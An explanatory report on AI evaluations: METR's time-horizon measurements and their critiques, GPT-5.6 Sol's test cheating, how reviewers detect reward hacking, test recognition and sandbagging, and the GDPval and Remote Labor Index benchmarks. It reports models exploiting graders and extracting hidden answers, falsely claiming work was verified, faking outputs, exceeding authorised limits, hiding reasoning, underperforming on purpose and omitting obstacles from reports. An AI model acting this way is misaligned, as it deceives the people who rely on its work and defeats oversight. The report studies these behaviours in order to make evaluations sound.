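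The choice of curve matters even more when an agent must rarely fail. At 99% reliability, the logistic curve gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 19 seconds, while Ord's model gives more than ten minutes. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could determine the result. It expects horizons at high reliability to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%.

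### What the number does not measure

The hours in a 12-hour horizon describe how long a task takes people, though they are often misread as how long an agent can work alone. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they look up less and often write code in one go. An agent could also run for days without its horizon changing.

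A model with a two-hour horizon can't do everything a person can do in two hours. GPT-5's horizon was about that long, but it failed every attempt at a third of the two-hour programming tasks. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so the same model might have a horizon of minutes in one occupation and weeks in another.

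The parts of a long task must also depend on one another. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them at the same time. METR means work like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

Comparing agents with employees needs the most care, because METR's testers have never seen the project before and their times resemble those of a new hire or a freelancer. Someone who has maintained a program for years might do in two hours what takes a newcomer eight. An agent with an eight-hour horizon would match two hours of the maintainer's work, and only on tasks as well defined as METR's. Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR's studies of whether agents' code could be merged found that agents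 do markedly worse when people judge the whole of their work.

### Time Horizon 1.1

In January 2026, METR replaced its original task set with a larger one, Time Horizon 1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old versions were confusing, easy to exploit or wrongly scored. This raised the total from 170 to 228, and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The move had little effect on the horizons, although GPT-4o and o3 did slightly but significantly better with the old software.

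The new tasks mattered more. The table gives 50% horizons in minutes, with METR's 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | Time Horizon 1.0 | Time Horizon 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

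Each new estimate falls within the old interval, so no single change is alarming. But the estimates for older models fell and those for newer models rose, which makes progress look faster. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which raises the estimated yearly growth in horizons from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. For models since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89. Over the whole period from 2019 it stayed at 196 days, but METR reused its previous estimates for the oldest models instead of rerunning them.

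METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, and acknowledges that it had no rigid rule for choosing them. A horizon therefore depends on the particular collection of tasks as well as the model. The 131-day figure is within the old interval of 129 to 211 days, but this offers limited reassurance because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two sets overlap heavily.

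The overall growth in time horizons is much too large to come from the choice of tasks. Lee lists horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 (the model behind the original ChatGPT), four minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That is a more than thousandfold increase in a little over three years, whereas revising the tasks changed individual estimates by at most 57%.

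### Objections to the tasks and the testers

Witkin first objects that the tasks are unrealistic, and he quotes METR's own list of how they differ from real work. The tasks are graded automatically, which leaves little room for judgment, and they involve no other people or agents. Few limit resources such as money or computing time, few penalize a single mistake, and the environment changes only when the agent changes it. METR also rated tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness". No model in the original study succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half, and Witkin argues that METR should have made this its main result.

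METR accepts that its tasks are cleaner than paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones. It replies that it never offered the horizon as a measure of whole jobs. That answers readers who read too much into the chart, but METR is also conceding most of Witkin's point about what the chart can show. However, the 30% figure covers only models from early 2025 and earlier, the best of which, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. It therefore can't show how well later models handle messy tasks.

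Some of the tasks may also be contaminated, since about 34% of all HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 families of related HCAST tasks in METR's original set and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten consisted of public tasks without public solutions. Recall would raise a model's success on only some tasks, which makes its horizon harder to interpret. These counts don't measure how often models recalled an answer. METR also keeps some of its tasks private, using only model providers that don't store the data.

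Keeping METR's tasks secret can't stop a developer from training on similar ones. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and receives a reward when its answer passes a check. This works best where software can do the checking, as it can for every task in METR's suite. A developer could train a model on thousands of small security puzzles and machine-learning exercises without seeing any of METR's, and the model's horizon would rise. The model would really be better at such work, but its higher score would exaggerate its progress on work that no program can check. METR's evidence of similar growth in other domains makes a gain confined to the suite less likely, but it doesn't rule out this exaggeration, because developers may be training on checkable tasks in those domains too.

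Witkin considers the human completion times a more serious problem than any of this. METR found its testers mainly through its employees' professional networks. The original study used 286 successful attempts on 97 HCAST tasks, or about three per task. Testers earned $50 to $100 an hour, so slower testers earned more per task.

The bonuses, however, encouraged testers to work quickly. As Witkin describes them, a tester who succeeded earned half their hourly rate for each hour of the testers' average time, and the fastest tester earned an additional full hourly rate for each of those hours. On a task that takes four hours on average, a tester paid $60 an hour would get $120 for succeeding and another $240 for being fastest. Taking an extra hour would bring in $60 but might lose the $240. A tester with no hope of finishing first would still have had a reason to work slowly.

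If every human time were double its true value, every model's horizon would be doubled too, but the doubling time wouldn't change because the models would stay the same number of doublings apart. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested this by rerunning METR's analysis with uncertain human times instead of fixed ones. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons were much less stable. An error as large as the typical difference between two testers would multiply or divide them by 2.3, which puts Claude Opus 4.6's horizon anywhere from about five hours to about 28.

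Some of the errors make the models look worse. METR's average of human completion times leaves out people who tried and failed, many of whom would have needed longer than those who succeeded. When ErnestScribbler took these failures into account, horizons rose by 28% to 47%.

The trend could still be distorted if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers. The times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest, so newer models, whose horizons depend on the hardest tasks, would look less capable than they are, and growth would look slower. ErnestScribbler couldn't check this and has asked METR for the data. Witkin is right that three acquaintances of METR's staff can't establish how long programmers in general take, but their times affect the trend much less than they affect any single horizon.

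### Running out of hard tasks

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually solves and some that it usually fails. By late 2025, it had few tasks that frontier models usually failed. Under Time Horizon 1.0, the upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate. The extra tasks in version 1.1 reduced this to 2.3 times. But METR had measured how long people took for only five of its 31 longest tasks and relied on estimates for the other 26.

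Claude Opus 4.6 then solved some of the hardest tasks in the set. Its estimated time horizon was 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months before. But the interval around that estimate ran from five hours to 66, as Lee reports. The top is 3.7 doublings above the bottom, or about 16 months of progress at the 131-day rate. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. The apparent jump since GPT-5.2 could reflect faster progress or chance in which few tasks the model failed.

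On 8 May 2026, METR added an early estimate for Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, along with a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* describes the excitement online at the model's result of roughly 16 hours, at the upper edge of METR's range. The model had clearly improved on its predecessors, but METR could no longer tell by how much. Later in the year, METR couldn't settle on a horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the result depended on how METR counted the model's cheating.

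METR could write longer tasks, but timing people on them is slow and expensive. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR employee doubted that colleagues could produce enough long tasks to keep up with the models through 2026. The employee guessed that agents' time horizon on software tasks like METR's would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, and thought it already did on some extremely well-specified tasks.

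The essay also questions whether a time horizon is still meaningful for tasks that long. A typical one-hour task is nearly impossible to split up, but a project that takes several weeks usually has parts that different people could do at the same time. Longer projects may therefore be more like METR's thousand separate mathematics problems, where the length reflects the amount of work more than the difficulty of any part.

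### The update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents new measurements of public models as evidence on whether AI can speed up AI research and development. Earlier that month, a heavily redacted METR study had suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic.

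*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review coverage, reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. METR added more open-ended work and tasks that should take people far longer than the original ones. The article gives the original chart's doubling time as four months. That matches the rate since 2023 in Time Horizon 1.1, but METR's first figure, in March 2025, was seven months.

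The human times for the longer tasks are estimates, and ErnestScribbler's analysis shows how errors in them could distort the trend. An error that affects all tasks equally doesn't change the doubling time, but an error on only the longest tasks does. If experts' estimates for those tasks were twice the true times, the newest models' time horizons would be overstated by up to one doubling, or about four months of progress. Estimates that were half the true times would understate it by the same amount.

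METR also included tasks that depend on judgment, which its earlier suites largely lacked. In one, models design new AI evaluations and METR's researchers score the designs. An evaluation can run perfectly and still be useless, for instance because it measures something nobody needs to know or because a model could pass it by a trick. Automatic tests would not detect such flaws. Researchers who design evaluations for a living are well placed to judge them, although their scores also reflect what METR finds useful.

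Newsroom America reports that METR's employees found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements could be true if METR's bar is competent work rather than work its staff would use, or if the statements describe different models. In either case, models have improved at designing evaluations in the past year but don't yet reliably produce ones that METR would adopt.

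In another judgment task, models score philosophical arguments, and they do worse than people. The task probably uses the same material as a test that METR ran before the release of Claude Opus 5.5. METR (2026) had access to that model for ten business days and gave it five tasks, one of which used a dataset of conceptual arguments that already had ratings. Another was a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. A training run can be timed, but even careful readers disagree about the quality of an argument, so a gap between a model's scores and the human ratings could reflect poor judgment or a defensible disagreement.

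Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies AI evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended work. OpenAI reported a similar gap that week, with its models doing worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. People disagree about what this gap means, as Newsroom America notes. The employees' tasks were both harder to do and harder to verify, so the lower scores don't show which of the two held the models back. Comparing tasks that take people equally long but differ in how easy the results are to check would help separate the two. That would require many costly human judgments, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

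## GPT-5.6 Sol: a result that depended on how cheating was counted

In June 2026, shortly before OpenAI released its new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR tried to measure the model's time horizon. The estimate was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model had cheated. METR (2026) published all three figures but did not endorse any of them.

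### METR's evaluation

OpenAI gave METR access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer built-in restrictions. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI also provided a guide to its Codex scaffold and updated answers to a METR questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR says it didn't change its conclusions or tone after that review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

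METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol on Time Horizon 1.1, its set of 228 software tasks. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold.

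| Treatment of the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |

The first two estimates are more than four and a half doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that, by the standard method, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. If the cheating runs count as successes, GPT-5.6 Sol is far ahead of both.

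A few runs can move the estimate this much because the set has few long tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. At six attempts per task, that makes 30 runs on long tasks.

### An example with 20 tasks

Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 20 long tasks, five of which take people 40 hours. The grader passes 11 attempts. Reviewers then read the transcripts and flag five of the passes as cheating, all on the 40-hour tasks. On the other 15 tasks, the model has six honest passes and nine failures.

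| Treatment of the five flagged runs | All 20 tasks | The five 40-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 6 of 20 (30%) | 0 of 5 |
| Counted as successes | 11 of 20 (55%) | 5 of 5 |
| Left out | 6 of 15 (40%) | no data |

The overall pass rate less than doubles between the first row and the second, but the pass rate on the longest tasks rises from 0% to 100%. The right-hand column matters most because a time horizon depends on how success changes with task length. With no successes at 40 hours, the fitted curve must fall below 50% before that point, whereas with five out of five it may not do so until well past the longest task in the set. If the flagged runs are left out, no data constrain the curve at the longest task lengths. METR had this problem with several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the third interval extends to 11,400 hours, more than five years of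 full-time work.

Each treatment also depends on an assumption about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting the flagged runs as failures assumes it would have solved none of the five tasks, counting them as successes assumes it would have solved all five, and leaving them out assumes it would have solved two, the same rate as on the rest. That last assumption is too generous if models cheat mainly when they are stuck, and there is some evidence that they do. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites a benchmark by Kunvar Thaman on which models that behaved well on standard tasks sometimes cheated on harder versions.

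METR still had to judge whether the model was dangerous, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research. The trend and the scores are reasonable evidence, but weaker than a measurement of METR's own, because the model may have cheated on the other benchmarks too.

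### What a pass records

A pass shows only that the output met the grader's criteria, so even a grader without SWE-bench's faults can pass a solution that the model didn't work out itself. Cursor, which makes a code editor, used a model to audit 731 transcripts of Claude Opus 4.8 working on SWE-bench Pro. Rogero reports that the auditing model classified 63% of the successful runs as cases where Claude had retrieved a known fix instead of working one out.

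The difference between passing a check and completing the work also matters outside tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from within the company. GPT-5.6 Sol edited a research draft to say that an equation had been computed and verified, despite having information that this was untrue. The script had only inserted the known target value. A grader that compared only the final number would have passed this work, but the researcher needed the calculation.

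Such cases are rare in ordinary use. OpenAI replayed part of its staff's coding work with the new model and looked for actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. Transformer puts the rate at about one task in 400. That is far higher than the rate for GPT-5.5, but far below the rates testers find on hard tasks with automatic graders.

### How reviewers find cheating

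METR combines language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, because each method misses cases. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a comparison of two methods on runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A search for implausibly high scores found three cases of cheating, and a language model instructed to look for cheating found four. Two of the cases were found by both methods, so together they found five. If the methods missed cases independently, the expected total would be 3 × 4 / 2, or six. The true number could well be higher, because subtle cheating is likely to escape both methods.

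People can also disagree about what counts as cheating. In one of METR's programming tasks, OpenAI's o3 often wrote code to read the answers from its environment, but no answers were stored there. METR counted these runs as cheating but acknowledged that the label was debatable. In another task, models used operations that the instructions ruled out, and METR couldn't tell whether they were exploiting a weak check or had forgotten the rule. Distinguishing a clever optimisation from a trick can take specialist knowledge, even with a complete transcript.

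Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable way to find out. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried this in its cybersecurity tests, which require models to find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the models' answers didn't consistently acknowledge attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Claude Opus 4.7, which sets how much reasoning it writes at each step, rarely wrote any for the step that broke the rules. AISI therefore uses both manual review and a monitor that reads the whole record of a run, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds.

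### Prompts, scaffolds and the cheating rate

METR believes that a scaffold's prompts and a task's exact wording can both affect how often a model cheats. Simply forbidding cheating seems to have little effect, at least on o3. In 2025, METR gave o3 a task about speeding up the training of a language model, with 20 runs for each version of the prompt, and counted how often it planned to cheat in its first response.

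| Addition to the prompt | Runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The result will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

Each of these results differs from the original prompt's by at most three runs, so chance could easily explain the differences. Access to the scoring program seems to have mattered more. METR found cheating in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST tasks, but more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, where the model could read the whole program. RE-Bench tasks are also harder, and METR ran them with a different scaffold, so it couldn't isolate the cause.

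Instructions can also lead a model to overstep more. OpenAI found this with GPT-5.6 Sol when the system prompt, the standing instructions that a scaffold gives a model, stressed persistence. The company suspects that training for persistence also contributed to METR's result. A tester who tells an agent never to give up may therefore get both more honest passes and more cheating.

This makes it hard to generalize a cheating rate from one test to another. GPT-5.6 Sol had the record cheating rate on METR's tasks, yet in AISI's cybersecurity tests it attempted to cheat in 12% of runs, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives 14.1% for the older GPT-5.4. All five models that AISI tested attempted to cheat in some runs, and the rate showed no clear trend with capability. Other studies disagree about the trend.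 Cursor found that more capable models generally cheat more, except for GPT models, while results from a test called SpecBench showed more capable models cheating less, according to Rogero.

### Cheating as evidence of ability

Finding and exploiting an unknown flaw in a test takes skill. The model has to understand the environment and notice what the designers overlooked, which is close to what security researchers do. Recording such a run as a plain failure hides information that evaluators would want when judging whether a model could be dangerous. In one AISI test that was accidentally impossible to solve, GPT-5.6 Sol ran code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's own systems. It did no damage, but it set off a security alert. Its score on that task does not reflect the abilities it displayed.

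A cheating run also doesn't show that the model couldn't have done the task properly, since a shortcut may just be quicker. The best evidence comes from removing the shortcut and running the test again. For example, when Scale AI's researchers blocked GitHub, the model that had copied solutions from it still solved about two-thirds of the tasks it had copied. At that rate, the model in the 20-task example would have solved three or four of the five flagged tasks without cheating, for a pass rate of about 47%, which is closer to the lenient count than to the strict one. But Scale AI's tests used coding tasks whose published fixes the model might have remembered, and the rate for METR's longest tasks could be much lower.

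The strict count is still defensible as a measure of useful work, because people who take the same tests rarely cheat. Human testers received bonuses for good results, yet in 2025 METR knew of only one who had cheated in the way models do. It had also caught a few starting their clocks late, which models can't do. A human pass is therefore usually evidence of the intended skill, and a model's pass is comparable only after someone has checked how the model got it.

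### Later models and the recognition of tests

GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's next flagship, appears to exceed its authorised limits much less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a very hard or impossible task. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none.

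How far that result applies outside the test depends partly on whether the model detected that it was being tested. OpenAI calls reasoning about how a grader or monitor will judge the work "metagaming", and it treats tests where this appears much like contaminated ones. A model that has identified a test's purpose may behave better than usual. It may also try to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task, or it may sandbag, which means deliberately doing badly to hide an ability.

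The signs are hard to interpret. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. OpenAI acknowledges that either the model noticed less often or its awareness had become less visible. In one of Apollo's tests for sandbagging, the model was completely wrong about the purpose of the test in about 70% of samples. In another, its accuracy didn't fall when Apollo gave it a reason to answer incorrectly.

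OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. It could also underperform without getting caught when testers instructed it to. This doesn't show that the model tends to do so without being instructed, and OpenAI found it better behaved overall. But these results make reading the chain of thought, one of the main methods for checking a score, less reliable. In June, METR had found some reassurance in how openly GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, and said that a sudden drop in visible misbehaviour could mean that models had learned to avoid detection.

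OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes OpenAI's report in the newsletter thezvi, suspects that the model held back on biology tests, where OpenAI measured very little progress. The outside evaluations don't settle whether it did. Sequitur Research found large improvements in biology, while SecureBio found some gains and some losses.

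## GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the expenditure horizon

A time horizon measures tasks in hours of human work. An employer also wants to know whether the result is good enough to pay for and how much it costs. OpenAI's GDPval and the Remote Labor Index (RLI) compare the quality of a model's work with a professional's. METR's expenditure horizon compares how much an agent and a human expert must spend to achieve the same improvement.

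### GDPval and its blind comparisons

OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025. It named the test after gross domestic product (GDP) because it started from the nine industries that contribute most to US GDP. From those industries, it chose 44 occupations whose work is mostly digital. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* describes these as jobs where people can do at least 60% of their tasks on a laptop.

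Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in all. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote from a price spreadsheet and looks up the World Health Organization standards it must meet. In another, a police firearms trainer writes a report for the chief on buying new duty rifles. The tasks took experts an average of seven hours.

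To score a model, experts compare its work with a professional's without knowing which is which, and rate it as better, as good or worse. The headline figure is usually the percentage of wins and ties combined. A model exactly as good as the professionals would win as often as it lost. If 14% of comparisons were ties, it would win 43% and lose 43%, so it would score 57% rather than 100%.

Claude Opus 4.1 led the first results with 47.6% on 220 of the tasks, just ahead of GPT-5, according to Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025). Models also worked roughly a hundred times faster than the experts, although this excludes the time an employer would need to check the work. Brand and Burnham report that GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026, with 60% wins and 14% ties, which means experts preferred its work more than twice as often as the professional's.

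Appearance may account for part of these scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1's win rate was 48% for slide presentations and 45% for spreadsheets, but only 14% for plain text, where GPT-5's was 22%. Claude may have been better at laying out documents, or the plain-text tasks may have been harder for it. Brand and Burnham couldn't tell how much OpenAI had encouraged the experts to judge as paying customers would, instead of by superficial features.

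Some tasks also get easier with time. Over half of the tasks depend on web research, and about 5% are written as if from a date that has now passed. One asks for a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model that takes the test today can look up what happened.

Outsiders can check only some of this because OpenAI published 220 tasks but not the scaffold. amaarora (2025) built a replacement scaffold in *GDPVAL*. Artificial Analysis runs its own version on the public tasks, using Gemini 3 Pro to compare different models' work. These comparisons can rank the models but can't show how any of them compares with a professional.

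OpenAI left GDPval out of its results table for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and has since moved to an internal second version. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes GDPval v2 as a test of long, complex workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design. Using real projects addresses a weakness of the first version, whose tasks experts had invented for the test. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol. These gains indicate continued progress on harder work, but they don't show how close the models are to professional quality.

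### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the RLI from work that people had already been paid to do (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025, *Remote Labor Index*). They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a freelancing platform. They excluded work that requires physical labour or contact with a client, and work whose success takes time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They bought most of their samples from 358 experienced freelancers, at an average of $41 per sample. The final set has 240 projects.

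Each project consists of the brief, any input files and the professional's finished work. Together the projects cost $143,991, or $600 on average, but half cost $200 or less. They took freelancers an average of 28.9 hours, with a median of 11.5. One of the longest, at 60 hours, was a 3D model of earbuds with five animations of their features. Another, at 30 hours, was an arrangement of "Singin' in the Rain" for a specified group of instruments.

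The judges see the AI's work next to the professional's and know which is which. They give it one of three ratings:

1. It satisfies the brief less well than the professional's work, or its quality is so much lower that a reasonable client would not accept it.
2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's work.

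The automation rate is the share of projects that a majority of three judges rated 2 or 3. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. This is weak evidence that the judges were reliable, because nearly all the work failed. Two judges who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree on 95% of them.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. Almost half of the failures involved amateurish work, and over a third involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped early. Agents did best at creating sound effects, separating vocals from music, designing logos, writing reports and retrieving data.

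Claude Opus 4.6 later reached 4.2%. Three newer models beat it in July 2026, with GPT-5.5 succeeding on 6.3% of the projects, Claude Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and Claude Fable 5 on 15.8%. Early reports, including Clark (2026) in *Import AI 464* and The Decoder, gave Fable 5 a rate of 16.1%, but that covered only 218 projects, with 35 successes. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the final figure of 15.8%, or 38 of 240 projects. Fable 5 still led Scale Labs' leaderboard on 23 July, before the release of Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

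With 240 projects, chance could move Fable 5's rate by four or five points either way. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is probably real, but Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by only five projects.

Better test conditions account for some of the rise since October. The first agents had an hour, $30 per project and little of the relevant software. Agents tested in July had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose output costs more. However, Brand and Burnham report that the evaluators had already extended the time limit and added software before testing Claude Opus 4.5, which still scored under 4%. The three models tested in July shared most of the new conditions but scored between 6% and 16%, so the choice of model matters a great deal.

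Even Fable 5 fails most projects. The Center for AI Safety shows Fable 5's work on three of them (a redesigned engagement ring, an animated advertisement for a tree-care company and an architectural project) and considers none of the three acceptable as finished work. On the architectural project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom that was supposed to show its 3D model. It had made the picture with an image generator, and the actual 3D model was crude and untextured.

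The fake also shows why the RLI still relies on human judges. To catch it, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect it, and current agents are weak at operating such software. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on four older systems, whose work people had accepted 3.3% of the time. The AI judge put newer models in roughly the right order but greatly overstated how good they were. It accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. OpenAI's automatic grader for GDPval came closer to human judgment, agreeing with experts about five percentage points less often than experts agreed with each other.

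### Why one test gave 74% and the other 4%

In February 2026, the top model score was 74% on GDPval and 4% on the RLI. Brand and Burnham compare the two tests with a third, APEX-Agents, for which professionals at the company Mercor wrote 480 tasks in investment banking, consulting and corporate law.

| | GDPval | RLI | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Experts wrote them | Past freelance projects | Experts wrote them and made them hard for models |
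| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Video, audio, 3D models, designs | Short written answers |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
| Material supplied | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs | Much more than the task needs |
| Who judges | Experts compare with human work | Experts compare with human work | A model checks against a list of facts |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 4% | 30% |

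Task length doesn't seem to explain why models do worse on the RLI than on GDPval, even though RLI projects take people four times as long. APEX-Agents has shorter tasks than either, and models did much worse on it than on GDPval. The Center for AI Safety also found that models' success on the RLI was no lower on projects that take people longer, and if anything slightly higher, so it decided not to calculate a time horizon from the RLI. For example, models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Models succeeded too rarely for the data to reveal a weak effect of length, but a strong one should have been visible.

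File types are a better explanation. The RLI required projects that people could assess by looking or listening, so it leans towards multimedia, where models are weaker than they are with text. The agents also had to use less capable alternatives to Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360, which don't run on the Linux desktops they were given. In one early scaffold, agents made videos with a separate video model, so even a good plan could end in a video with garbled lettering.

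GDPval and the RLI both supply only what the task needs, so the amount of context can't explain the gap between them. Extra context may help explain APEX-Agents' lower scores. One of its questions, about whether leaked data counts as personal under European privacy law, comes with another client's files and other countries' privacy laws, and the model has to work out what is relevant, as an employee would. But its tasks are also deliberately harder, and Brand and Burnham suspect that an awkward set of 79 tools held the models back, so the 30% doesn't isolate the effect of the extra context.

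GDPval judges compare a model's work with a professional's, so a usable report loses if the professional's is slightly better. RLI judges can accept work that is a little less polished as long as it satisfies the brief, which should favour models on the RLI. But a GDPval report can win without being good enough to use, if the professional's is worse. RLI judges also know which work came from the AI, and they may be stricter with it.

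### A share of projects and a share of their value

An automation rate counts a $50 logo and a $10,000 animation equally. Suppose a company buys ten projects for a total of $4,000: six logos at $50 each, three reports at $200 each and an animated film at $3,100.

| | Acceptable work | Automation rate | Value of that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Five logos and one report | 60% | $450 (11%) |
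| Agent B | The film | 10% | $3,100 (78%) |

Agent A's rate is six times Agent B's, but the work Agent B completes is worth almost seven times as much. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also report "dollars earned", the total price of the projects an agent completes acceptably. The two measures could give very different results on the RLI, where the average project price is three times the median.

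Neither figure accounts for the agent's cost. Mazeika and colleagues' "autoflation" partly does. It is the percentage by which the projects' total cost falls if the buyer uses the cheapest acceptable option for each. If each attempt costs $30, Agent A's six successes cost $180 and replace $450 of human work, so the total falls by $270, or about 7%. But a buyer who tried Agent A on all ten projects would also pay $120 for its four failures, and so would save only $150, less the cost of checking all ten results.

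Fable 5 succeeded in 38 of 240 attempts on the RLI. If each success were worth the average price of $600, together they would replace $22,800 of human work, or $95 per attempt. Using Fable 5 on every project would save money only if an attempt cost less than $95 on average, including the time to check it. A buyer who knew which kinds of project suited Fable 5 could do far better by using it only on those.

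### Agents' Last Exam and partial credit

A test can also give credit for work that is partly right. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collected projects from over 250 experts in 55 fields, and many of the projects had taken days or weeks. Programs grade nearly all of the work and give each task a score from 0 to 1. Most tasks have a condition that the work must meet to score above 0. For example, if an agent's instructions for a cutting machine would make the tool collide with something, the score is 0 even if the shape is otherwise accurate.

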